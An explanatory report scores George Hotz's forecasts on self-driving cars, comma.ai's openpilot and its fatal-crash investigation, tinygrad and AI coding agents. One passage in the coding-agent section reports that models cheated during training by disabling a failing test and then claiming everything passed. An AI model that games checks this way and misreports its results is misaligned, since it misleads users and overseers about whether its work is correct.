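# George Hotz's predictions about self-driving cars and AI, 2015 to 2026: what he said, what happened and how his views changed

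## What did George Hotz claim in 2015, and how can his predictions be scored?

George Hotz (born 1989), known online as geohot, is an American programmer and entrepreneur. In 2007, at 17, he unlocked the iPhone to work with carriers other than AT&T. He later broke into Sony's PlayStation 3, posted the console's secret key in 2011, and settled Sony's resulting lawsuit. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026), he dates his hacking to 2007–2014 and says he has spent his whole career since then on AI. In September 2015 he founded comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars and publishes its driving software, openpilot, as open source. He stepped back in 2022. Teslarati's *Comma AI founder George Hotz is stepping down from the company* reported that he no longer felt "capable" of leading it, but he stayed on as president and sole board member, according to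 TechCrunch's *George Hotz, aka ‘geohot,’ is leaving Comma.ai for a lofty AI project*. That November he started tiny corp to make AI computing cheap. Tesla North's *Comma AI’s George Hotz ‘Taking Time Away’ from the Self-Driving Company* (2022) reported that he described it at the time as "a hobby".

It is less clear whether he has since left comma.ai altogether. In a January 2026 thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one commenter called him the company's president and majority owner. Another replied that Hotz's LinkedIn profile listed his presidency as ending in November 2025, but added that he had seen no other news of it. In December 2025, a comment under Hotz's name in Hacker News' *Five Years of Tinygrad* referred to comma.ai as "they". Yet in July 2026 geohot (2026) wrote in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, "At comma, we ship a hardware product".

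Throughout this time, Hotz has made blunt public forecasts about self-driving cars, AI software, the AI business and the danger of AI. He made the first of them in 2015, when he unveiled a self-driving car.

### The car in the garage

In December 2015 Bloomberg Businessweek ran *The First Person to Hack the iPhone Built a Self-Driving Car*, a profile of Hotz by Ashlee Vance, who had recently written a biography of Elon Musk. According to CleanTechnica's *Geohot Takes On Tesla Autopilot From His Garage* (2015), Hotz contacted Vance himself to show off what he had been working on since leaving Vicarious, an AI start-up, that summer.

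The car was a white 2016 Acura ILX sedan. According to Allen's *iPhone Hacker George Hotz Built a Self-Driving Car in His Garage*, Hotz added a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a camera by the rearview mirror, a Linux computer in the glove box, a joystick and a 21.5-inch dashboard screen. IBTimes UK's *Tesla picks fight with Bloomberg over George Hotz homemade self-driving car story* describes how the computer took in the lidar and camera images and controlled the steering, gears and pedals. Hotz took Vance for a test drive, and the car drove itself on the highway with almost no human input. Jalopnik's *The First Guy To Hack An iPhone Built His Own Autonomous Car* judged it to be roughly as capable as Autopilot, the driver-assistance feature that Tesla had released two months earlier. That was impressive for one man's project, but the system was only for highway driving.

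The car learned from the way Hotz drove, as Ubergizmo (2015) noted. The alternative is for engineers to write rules by hand, such as how many degrees to steer right when the car comes within a certain distance of the left line, with more rules for a faded line or a truck straddling it. A learning system instead records what the sensors detect and what the human does with the wheel and pedals at that moment, and the software adjusts itself until it can predict the human's action from the scene. Nobody has to define good driving, but the system is only as good as its examples. If the recordings include no mattress on the road, the training doesn't determine what the car will do when it meets one, and there is no written rule for an engineer to check.

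Around this demonstration Hotz made, or Bloomberg reported, a set of claims:

- He had built the car in about a month.
- He had done it for what Auto123's *First iPhone Hacker Builds Self-Driving Car in Garage* calls a "fraction of the cost" of the big developers' products, using off-the-shelf electronics.
- The software came to 2,000 lines of code. This figure survives in Musk's retort to it.
- The vision technology of Mobileye, the supplier whose chip Tesla used to see the road, was "absurd", and Hotz could build something better.
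- Musk had offered him a lucrative contract if he managed it.

Within a year, Hotz was about to sell a $999 device called the comma one when NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sent him a letter threatening daily fines. He scrapped the device and gave the software away (Fortune, 2017).

### What Musk and Tesla said back

The contract is the least clear item, because Bloomberg and Musk described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Musk had offered a multimillion-dollar bonus, payable when Tesla could "discontinue" Mobileye. Musk told Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, that a Tesla employee had brought Hotz in as a possible recruit, and that Hotz announced he would beat Mobileye and asked what that would be worth. Musk answered that "if it were true, it would be worth millions of dollars", but that he did not think it was true. Hotz wanted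 to bet that a car running his system would hold its lane along Interstate 405 on the way from Los Angeles to San Diego. Musk declined. He suspected that Hotz could make it work on one stretch of road, but thought this would prove little about roads everywhere. Both accounts mention large sums that depended on beating Mobileye, but they differ on whether Musk had made an offer or humored a boast.

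The story led investors to sell Mobileye's shares, and Tesla moved to stop the speculation, Fortune (2015) reported. Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015), dated December 16, called it "extremely unlikely" that one person, or even a small company without extensive engineering validation, could produce an autonomous driving system fit for production vehicles. Tesla considered a demo on a known stretch of road easier, and said it had had one two years before. Getting a learning system to be 99% correct is relatively easy, Tesla wrote, but driving on roads requires 99.9999%. By those figures, the finished system must cut the demo's error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000.

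Tesla also insisted that it had designed Autopilot in-house, rather than repackaging a vendor's product as the article suggested, and that it would keep using Mobileye's chip, which it called "the best in the world at what it does". Neither account of Autopilot's origins was complete. Electrek (2015) found that Tesla had built features on top of Mobileye's technology, including the self-learning, but that Mobileye sold hardware packages very similar to the one in Tesla's cars. Seven months later, Fortune's *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (2016) reported the split, though Hotz's software had no part in replacing Mobileye's chip.

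Musk's own criticism was sharper. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec, and 2,000 lines of code would not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases". His criticism of the line count is only partly fair, because in a system that learns from examples, most of the behavior comes from the trained parameters rather than the code. His point about corner cases is sound, because a smooth hour on a Californian highway doesn't show how the car will handle snow, dust or other people's bad driving. Gathering that evidence takes a great many miles.

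### Who is responsible when the car errs

Much of the confusion in 2015 came from the phrase "self-driving car", which covered both Hotz's Acura and a vehicle with no steering wheel. Engineers and regulators now use a scale from 0 to 5, which is easiest to understand by asking whether the driver or the car is responsible for avoiding a stopped truck ahead.

At Level 2 it was the driver's. The car steers and brakes, but the human must watch the road the whole time and step in when the system gets something wrong. At Level 4 no human in the car has that job. The system and the company behind it carry the responsibility, within a limited area or set of conditions: one city, say, or dry weather. Level 5 removes the limit, so that the car can go anywhere a person could drive, with nobody responsible but the machine's makers. (At Level 3, in between, the human may look away but must take over when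 the car asks.)

By this test Hotz's car was Level 2, and his own description of it fits that label. After California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter in January 2016, he replied that the state's rules did not cover his product because it needed constant monitoring and intervention by the driver, Fortune (2016) reported. But regulators can still investigate the manufacturer when the driver is responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

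Whether Tesla's correction was right also depends on which level it meant by "autonomous driving system." If it meant something like Autopilot, which was Level 2, then Tesla was saying that a small company could not do what comma.ai went on to do. The statement seems much easier to defend if it meant Level 4. NHTSA's scale in 2015 stopped at Level 4, which meant a car that handled every safety-critical function for an entire trip, so when Musk said "level 4" that year, he meant full autonomy.

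### Rules for scoring

People who already think Hotz is a prophet or a crank will remember the predictions that support their view, so the scoring rules have to come before the results.

To be scored, a forecast needs an event that someone other than the forecaster can check, and ideally a date. Calling Mobileye "absurd" includes neither. Without a date, a forecast that something will happen can never be proved wrong, and a forecast that it won't can never be proved right. In July 2026, Hotz mocked the idea that AI will suddenly take over everything and wrote, "I'll bet you everything I have that this doesn't happen." He set no end date, so he could lose the bet if a takeover happened but could never win it.

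A conditional forecast can be scored only once its condition comes true. In the same interview, Musk said he thought Hotz would have a product competitive with Mobileye's if he built a small company, raised money, and spent a few years on testing and painful bug fixes. That forecast couldn't be scored in 2015, but it could once comma.ai had put in those years. The bet that would have paid millions for beating Mobileye can't be scored, because Musk turned it down and nobody ran the test.

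This report separates Hotz's boasts about his own product from his forecasts about the world. A founder has a motive to talk up what he sells, and his claims about it are closer to promises than predictions because he has some power to make them come true. Most of the Bloomberg material consists of such boasts, including the month in the garage, the low cost and the better-than-Mobileye vision system. Hotz's most striking 2015 forecast about the world appeared in a speaker biography that USENIX, a computing association, ran for a 2016 conference. It calls AI the last problem humanity will ever have to solve and gives Hotz's belief that we have "about 19 years left on this planet", which would mean until about 2034, counting from 2015.

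A retraction is recorded alongside the original prediction but doesn't erase it. In July 2026, Hotz wrote that he had once expected a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for anyone to respond, and that trying to build real things had changed his mind. He deserves credit for saying so, but his 19-year prediction will still be scored against its original deadline.

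Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It *held up* if the event happened as described, at about the time he gave. It *partly held up* if the event came somewhat late or in a narrower form, or if only half of a two-part claim came true. It *failed* if the date passed without the event, or if the opposite happened. It is *unresolved* if its date, such as 2034, has not arrived, and *untestable* if it is too vague to check.

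### A worked example: Musk's two years

Musk is a good test case because he made a much more specific forecast than any of Hotz's in that same December 2015 interview. "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years," he said. Korosec took this to mean a vehicle that could operate in any condition and on any road, so the forecast can be scored by whether such a vehicle existed by about the end of 2017.

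Musk attached two caveats that a fair score has to account for. He required that the car be less likely to have an accident than a human driver, which made his prediction harder to meet. He also expected regulators to approve the technology after it was ready, a year later in general and five or more years later in some places. The absence of driverless Teslas on the streets in 2018 therefore did not by itself prove him wrong, because the technology might have been ready but not yet approved.

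The technology was not ready by the deadline. Tesla's first robotaxis appeared in Austin in June 2025, seven and a half years later. According to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), there were about a dozen, each with a human observer in the front seat. A dozen supervised cars in one city fall far short of driving on any road in any condition, whatever regulators were doing. In California, Tesla's system was still Level 2 in February 2026 and needed a human behind the wheel at all times, according to *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026). The blog is openly hostile to Tesla, but this doesn't affect the classification.

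The verdict is *failed*. Fifteen months before the interview, Musk had estimated more cautiously that the technology for a fully autonomous car would be ready in five or six years. The shorter forecast did not replace that one, which also failed when its deadline passed in 2020.

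## How did his forecasts about self-driving cars turn out?

Hotz's easiest promise to check was about his own product, and it failed in under seven weeks. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in September 2016, he announced the comma one, a $999 device that would add driver assistance to an existing car, and said comma.ai would ship it by the end of the year. On October 27, NHTSA sent the company a letter and a special order, a legal demand for information. The agency was investigating whether the device complied with federal regulations and said it could prohibit the sale, Fortune reported. It asked how owners would install the device, how it worked and what kept it safe, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论. Hotz canceled the comma one the next day, before comma.ai had begun marketing it.

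### What comma.ai built instead

On November 30, 2016, comma.ai released openpilot for free, along with plans for the Comma Neo, a device that hobbyists could build themselves. According to Fortune (2016), the release was meant to get around the regulators and to improve the software quickly with outside help. Within half a day, people on a forum were working on versions for older Tesla Model S cars and the Ford Fusion. The company described openpilot as "on par with Tesla Autopilot at launch, and better than all other manufacturers."

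Independent support for that founder's boast came in November 2020, when Consumer Reports ranked openpilot, running on a device called the comma two, above every other driver-assistance system on the market, including Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise. The boast only *partly held up*, because this evidence came four years after the claim. Musk's conditional forecast was that Hotz could rival Mobileye after a few years' work with a small company. Many carmakers build their assistance systems on Mobileye's chips, so openpilot's first place is good evidence that this forecast *held up*. The ranking also counts against Tesla's "extremely unlikely" assessment, if Tesla was talking about Level 2.

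Openpilot had driven 25 million miles by October 2020. By late 2026, comma.ai counted about 414 million miles in more than 30,000 cars and listed over 350 compatible models. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999, the price Hotz named for the comma one ten years earlier.

Openpilot is still Level 2, although comma.ai advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have". In a record attempt in April 2024, a 2017 Toyota Prius with a comma 3X crossed the United States in 43 hours and 18 minutes, with openpilot driving for 98.4% of the trip. If that percentage refers to time, people drove for about 40 minutes. That is little work for a driver who is already in the car, but a driverless car would need to handle those minutes itself.

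### Five crashes

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA took its second action against comma.ai by opening an investigation, Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers openpilot and the last three generations of hardware (the comma three, comma 3X and comma four), an estimated 30,000 devices. Five cars equipped with these devices had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured 11 others. In the document Lambert quotes, NHTSA wrote that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles."

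The agency learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, from the police, and from the reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order on automated driving. Lambert found four of the five in the public data. Three of them show how different the circumstances were:

- In Louisiana in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle. State police described what appears to be the same crash to reporters: the RAV4 struck an empty police car standing in the left lane with its lights on, and two passengers in the RAV4's back seat died.
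- In Missouri in September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph and caused serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court papers, reported that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
- In Utah in July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped sedan at about 56 mph.

In its most substantial public response, which concerns Louisiana, Comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, identifies the software as FrogPilot, a version of openpilot made by outside developers. Neither the company nor Hotz had answered TechCrunch's requests for comment by late September.

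The third-party software does not necessarily clear comma.ai of blame for the crash. Openpilot is open source, so anyone can publish a modified version, or fork. Comma.ai forbids forks from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on extreme steering and braking commands. It bans offenders from its servers, but their software can still drive a car. If a feature that the fork's developers added caused the crash, they are the obvious people to blame. But a fork usually keeps most of openpilot, including the neural network that interprets the road, and a fault there would be traceable to comma.ai.

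Investigators also have to work out which system was controlling the brakes. On some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others it only steers and the carmaker's adaptive cruise control keeps the distance from the car ahead. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, cites early reports from Rivian owners that openpilot relied on Rivian's own radar for distance. On a car set up that way, the carmaker could be responsible for the failure to slow down.

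Other companies' systems have the same weakness. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal 2024 crashes in which Ford's hands-free BlueCruise failed to stop for stationary vehicles. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. Part of the cause is that radar picks up so many stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, that designers of cruise control have often filtered them out to avoid false braking. Openpilot's documentation lists stationary vehicles in the same lane among the conditions that can impair it.

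Openpilot also brakes gently by design. The international standard it follows for adaptive cruise control limits braking at highway speed to about 3.5 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car going 56 mph (25 meters per second) takes about 90 meters to stop (25² ÷ (2 × 3.5)). A driver braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, can stop in about 40 meters. So even when the software detects the stopped car, the driver may have to brake harder than openpilot will.

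That makes driver monitoring essential, which is why the Missouri crash is the most worrying of the three. Comma.ai's devices have a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness. If the driver really was asleep, NHTSA needs to establish whether the monitoring was running, what warnings it gave, and what the system did when nobody responded. A device that controls only the steering can do little except sound an alarm or stop steering, and it is dangerous to stop steering at 80 mph.

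NHTSA confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but it has not found a defect, and a device can be on without steering the car. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026), the agency will "evaluate system performance and safeguards". It may then close the case or escalate it, or the case may lead to a recall.

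### Is three deaths in 414 million miles a good record?

Comparing openpilot's death rate with the US average is nearly useless for judging its safety. Three deaths in 414.6 million miles is 0.72 per 100 million miles, which is 40% below the 2024 rate of about 1.2 for all US driving.

Three deaths are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.15 to 2.1 per 100 million miles, so the system could be several times safer than average or nearly twice as dangerous. Two more deaths would raise the rate to 1.2 and erase the advantage. Excluding the two Louisiana deaths because of FrogPilot would lower it to 0.24, but a fair calculation would then also have to exclude the miles driven on forks.

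The death count may be incomplete. The Standing General Order dates only from 2021, while openpilot's miles go back to 2016, and comma.ai can report only the crashes it hears about. Lambert could not find one of the five crashes in the public data. The three crashes described above all happened within eleven months, so the death rate per mile might be much higher for the past year than for the past decade.

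The miles are also easier than average, because people use openpilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and in fairly new cars with modern safety equipment. Comma.ai publishes only a total that combines the miles openpilot drove with the miles its owners drove themselves. Even a perfect count would measure how openpilot does with a human who is supposed to catch its mistakes, not how it would do alone.

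For the same reasons, the five crashes don't prove that openpilot is dangerous. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby, told the government in 2026 that NHTSA's crash reports cannot show whether a feature is safe because they are not adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles. The lobby has an obvious interest and was complaining about the burden of reporting, but it is right about the statistics. A useful comparison would need crash rates per mile with openpilot engaged, by type of road, and for similar cars on the same roads without it.

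### Learned driving, cameras and lidar

Hotz's technical bet had two parts, which fared differently. One was that cars should learn to drive from examples. In traditional designs, one program finds the lanes and vehicles, another predicts where the vehicles will go, and a third plans a path. Openpilot instead uses a single neural network that takes in camera images and predicts the path the car should follow. Comma.ai trains it on driving data that users' cars upload. To follow that path, the device sends steering, gas and brake commands over the car's internal network, which carmakers built for their own assistance features.

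Hotz's bet on machine learning held up, and the industry moved toward his approach. Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a trained network in 2024, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also relies heavily on learned models.

Hotz also said that cameras would be enough and that lidar was a mistake, although his own 2015 Acura had carried one. He was right that a good driver-assistance system doesn't need lidar, since openpilot and Tesla's system both work without it. But the argument over lidar was mainly about driverless cars, and there the evidence goes against him. Waymo has carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

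Tesla's difficulties are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of Tesla's self-driving software that included nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, Newsday reported. The cameras had failed to detect hazards, and the software had not alerted drivers quickly enough. Lidar also has trouble in thick fog, so it might not have prevented all nine crashes. "Lidar was a mistake" has so far failed as a forecast about driverless cars. A large camera-only service without human supervisors would be a reason to reconsider that assessment.

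### Who would solve self-driving

Hotz also predicted that engineers would solve self-driving without regulators or carmakers. He was mostly right about the carmakers. Waymo, the leading driverless service, came from a technology company, while General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024. But Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers, and openpilot works only on cars built with electronic steering and, usually, adaptive cruise control.

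His forecast *partly held up*, but he was wrong about regulators. NHTSA's questions led him to cancel his first product, and the agency has also scrutinized Waymo, which issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the software update had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

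Hotz also said comma.ai would be the Android to Tesla's Apple, with open software on many brands of car, against one company that makes everything itself. This prediction also *partly held up*, because he was right about the kind of product but far off on its reach. Openpilot runs on cars from 27 brands, and outside developers modify it freely. Their forks have given comma.ai a version of Android's old problem, that nobody controls what is running on all the devices. But Android became the most widely used phone system in the world because phone makers shipped it, while comma.ai sells its devices to individual car owners. Americans bought roughly 15.7 million vehicles of the 2025 model year, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, so all the cars with a comma device equal about 0.2% of a single year's sales. 汽车商业评论 notes that carmakers prefer to keep control of their own software,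 data and safety responsibilities, which makes it hard to see how comma.ai would match Android's reach.

Hotz's boldest forecast, made in 2019 and again in 2020, was that Tesla would reach Level 5 first and comma.ai would follow one to two years later. Nobody has reached Level 5. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, found that vehicles needing little or no driver involvement were "generally limited to specific services in select cities" (*Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, 2026). The forecast remains *unresolved* because Hotz gave no date for Tesla's arrival.

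This forecast isn't going well. Waymo reached Level 4 autonomy years before Tesla's supervised robotaxis appeared in Austin in June 2025. Tesla began offering some Austin rides without a human observer in January 2026, but a service confined to particular cities is at most Level 4, however many cars it has. If the Austin launch counted as Tesla's breakthrough, comma.ai would have until mid-2027 to match it under Hotz's timetable. Comma.ai's product still needs a driver to watch the road.

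Hotz was more accurate when he called the early forecasts of full autonomy hubris. Musk's 2015 forecast that it would arrive within two years had failed by 2018, and in late 2026 even the leading driverless cars operate only in limited areas and still make mistakes around school buses. Hotz's judgment was partly hindsight, however, and it is hard to reconcile with his own confidence that a small company could reach Level 5 a year or two after Tesla.

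### How many people does a Waymo need?

In June 2025 Hotz said that Waymo needed more than one human per car. If that were true, Waymo would have taken the driver out of the car without saving any labor. Whether he was right depends on which workers are included in the count.

The forecast most naturally refers to the people who stand by to help when a car's software can't resolve a situation, and on that reading it was wrong by a wide margin. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The assistants mostly provide information the software requests, such as whether a blocked lane is passable, while the software drives the car.

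A broader count that included mechanics, cleaners, roadside crews and engineers might come much closer to one person per car. Readers could learn something about Waymo's costs from that count, but very little about whether the cars can drive themselves. Airlines, for example, employ far more people than they have planes, even though the planes have working autopilots.

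## Was he right about cheap AI computing, coding agents and who would profit?

In May 2023, six months after he founded tiny corp, Hotz announced that the company had raised $5.1 million and would "commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Commoditizing it would mean that people buy computing power as they buy gasoline, on price, regardless of who made the chip. In 2023 the chip's maker mattered a great deal, because almost all AI software ran best on Nvidia's chips.

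### The software bet

Hotz thought Nvidia's rivals had good enough chips but bad software. AMD's best gaming card did a lot of arithmetic for its price. But most researchers write their neural networks in PyTorch, a framework with hundreds of operations that somebody has to tune for each kind of chip, and Nvidia had a head start of more than a decade on that work. Tinygrad breaks every network into a few dozen basic operations, so supporting a new chip takes much less work.

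It also merges steps before running them. To multiply two long lists of numbers and add a third, a simple framework writes the products to memory and then reads them back for the addition. Merged code multiplies and adds while the numbers are still on the chip. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so this can save a lot of time.

Tiny corp delivered the computer it had promised. Hotz had advertised 738 teraflops for $15,000, and in 2024 the company began shipping the tinybox, with six AMD gaming cards, at that price. But the cards kept crashing, and Hotz blamed much of the trouble on AMD's firmware, closed code that runs on the card and that tinygrad could not replace. He complained loudly. Tiny corp added a $25,000 version with Nvidia cards and wrote its own driver to avoid most of AMD's software. In June 2024 it got AMD cards into the training results of MLPerf, the industry's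 standard speed contest, a year before AMD itself entered. By the end of 2025 it had a contract with AMD to do the same with AMD's data-center chips.

Hotz's bet on software was partly right. A handful of programmers made AMD's cards usable for training, which suggests that software was a large part of the problem. But some of that software was AMD's own, and only AMD could fix it.

The larger plan has no date, so it is *unresolved*, but it isn't going well. Petaflops did get cheaper, but much of the drop came from Nvidia. In October 2025 it launched a desktop computer advertised at one petaflop for $3,999, though that figure counts operations on 4-bit numbers and Hotz was counting 16-bit ones, so it overstates the machine's performance by his measure. Tiny corp was then selling about $2 million of hardware a year, roughly what Nvidia's data-center business took in every five minutes.

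Tinygrad also has its own test for leaving alpha, the stage when software is still unfinished. It must reproduce a common set of research papers on one Nvidia GPU twice as fast as PyTorch. This is hard because PyTorch performs best on Nvidia's chips. The test is *unresolved* too. Hotz claimed no such result in his post of November 30, 2026, though he mentioned running Kimi K3.1, a large Chinese open-weight model, in tinygrad on his own machines. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, geohot (2026) wrote that he had always imagined tinygrad would contain a powerful search for fast GPU code, and that the search turned out to be "just an LLM".

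### From "agents cannot program" to "that was dumb"

This must have been a surprise, because he had spent much of the previous year arguing that language models couldn't program. He had earlier called OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, the first model capable of programming at all, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* (2026).

By September 2025 he was less enthusiastic about AI coding. In *AI Coding* he wrote that "the best model of a programming AI is a compiler", which translates code into machine instructions. On this view, the AI translates English into code, and English is a vague language to program in. He also wrote that AI makes people feel 20% more productive but "in reality makes you 19% slower". Hacker News readers argued over that claim in a thread copied on frontpage.

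Those numbers come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. It was a good experiment, but it tested only a few people, who already knew their code very well and used the tools of early 2025. Hotz treated the result as a general fact about AI. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers didn't want to give up AI for half their tasks, which made the results hard to interpret.

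He went much further on May 24, 2026, predicting in *The Eternal Sloptember* that the adoption of coding agents would be "one of the most costly mistakes in the field's history". He had tried them for six months, on parts of tinygrad and on reverse-engineering a USB chip, and each time suspected that he could have done the work better and faster by hand. He wrote that an agent makes most of its progress at the start and then "gives you a slot machine lever to pull" while you hope it will finish the job.

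He argued that a language model imitates the code it has seen. As the imitation improves, the mistakes remain but get harder to spot, because clean syntax and good grammar no longer show that whoever wrote the code understood it. He sided with Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, and said he didn't think models like this would ever be able to program. He said real programming agents would need "world models", internal models of how things behave.

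Seven weeks later Hotz conceded that he "might have been a little harsh". In his July post, he reported "some boost" from the models and again compared them to compilers, which also make programmers more productive, though nobody says that compilers program. He still thought all code people produced by prompting alone was slop, and asked where all the new software was if productivity had really soared.

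The retraction came on November 30, and it rests on three trials:

- He gave several models the first week's assignment from 10-411, which 凤凰网's *越狱iPhone第一人霍兹：AI编程已超过我* (2026) describes as a course on machine learning compilers. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was the only one to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as that of Kimi, Opus or GLM.
- Google's Gemini Neon became the first model to beat him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. He set it to work on tinygrad's.
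- Anthropic's Fable 5.2 directed a group of Opus models to build a server on top of tinygrad. They kept improving it against benchmarks until it performed better than anything he could build, "at least with any sort of time control".

In the spring he had expected progress to level off, because he thought a model trained on mediocre data would be mediocre. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he wrote. A model that only imitates is unlikely to write better code than its examples. But the labs also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This doesn't limit the model to what people have already written. In May he had dismissed this kind of training because models learned to cheat by disabling a failing test and then reporting that everything passed. That is a fault in the scoring, which the labs can fix. Hidden tests,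 like those in the course assignment, make cheating much harder.

凤凰网 points out that these were Hotz's own trials, not an independent benchmark. They were also small, and a computer could check all three results by testing whether the code passed and whether the kernel or server ran faster. Still, Hotz was judging work in his own specialty and had every reason to find fault. Based on his own trials, his claim that "agents cannot program" *failed* within about six months.

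### Were agents still a costly mistake?

The trials do not test the other half of the May forecast, which was about organizations. Hotz thought that strong programmers would notice when an agent's work was bad. Weak programmers would not, and they would produce ten times as much of it. He expected average quality to fall in large companies, where mistakes take longer to discover. Even an agent that writes better kernels than Hotz could lower quality this way if its user doesn't know what to ask for or can't tell whether the agent delivered it.

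Two projects from 2026 count heavily against him. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, to Rust. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). The engineer who drove most of that work put the AI bill at $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub is part of Microsoft, the kind of large organization that Hotz was worried about.

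But rewrites suit coding agents unusually well. The old program already does what the new one should, so the agent can compare the two, and nobody has to decide what to build. Bun's port averaged nearly 50,000 lines a day, too many for people to read carefully, so its quality depends on the tests.

Most studies of everyday programming are less favorable. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon followed open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The projects sped up a lot at first, but the gain faded, while the added complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers remained. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes and spent 91% longer reviewing them. Both studies predate the models that changed Hotz's mind. Better models may write cleaner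 code, but they will also write more of it. One programmer in the September 2025 thread said he wrote code perhaps 400% more efficiently and now spent the vast majority of his time reading it.

Even enthusiasts concede part of this. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who joined Anthropic in May 2026, says skilled use of agents brings a gain of far more than tenfold, but The Decoder also quotes him calling their code bloated, brittle and "really gross". *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mario Zechner, who built a framework for coding agents, arguing that a human can add only so many mistakes in a day, whereas a team of agents has no such limit.

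Whether this becomes a disaster depends mostly on whether testing can replace reading the code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu says he thinks it can. He has seen a process with heavy testing and no review produce much better software than any process that relied on review, and he is fairly comfortable shipping large amounts of agent-written code that way. But he spent the first decade of his career at a company whose testing methods suit agents. Most companies don't test like that, so Hotz could be right about them even if Luu's own approach works.

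The forecast is untestable as worded because it gives no date and no way to measure "most costly". He came closer to a testable prediction when he asked whether macOS would get better or worse over the next two years, given that Apple was reportedly pushing AI on all its engineers. He clearly expected it to get worse, which can be checked in May 2028.

### Who keeps the money

Hotz has argued since February 2025 that AI will create a great deal of value, but that the companies building it won't be able to keep that value. He laid out the reasoning step by step in a June 2026 post about holes.

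In *AI will be massively deflationary*, geohot (2026) argued that AI will make most knowledge work cheaper and shrink the market for it. He compared this to tractors replacing people who dig holes. If several companies make tractors, competition pushes the price of a hole down toward what it costs to dig one by tractor. Holes become ten times cheaper, and since people only need so many, the market shrinks. Investors are therefore wrong to assume that the money that went to the diggers will go to the tractor company. He expects the same for knowledge work because the technology for making models is easy to copy for anyone willing to pay for computing and data, and because Chinese labs give their models away.

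The claim about demand is the weaker of the argument's two parts. If a tenfold price cut leads people to buy three times as many holes, spending on holes falls by 70%, but if they buy twenty times as many, it doubles. Software may be more like the second case, since Hotz himself predicted in May that agents would lead to more code, apps and features than ever before.

The claim about competition matters more. If a job is worth $100 to a customer and costs $5 to do with AI, a monopolist can charge almost $100, but two equally good rivals will undercut each other until the price is near $5. If one model saves the customer $20 of checking and repairs compared with the other, its owner can charge about $20 more. The labs' profits therefore depend on how far they stay ahead of each other and of the free models.

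Hotz's November trials offer a small amount of evidence on both sides. The best model for each of his three jobs came from a different company, as he would expect if no company is gaining a monopoly. In the course assignment, he grouped Anthropic's Opus with Kimi and GLM, which are open-weight. But all three winners were closed models. Open-weight models are some months behind, and for now that lead is worth paying for.

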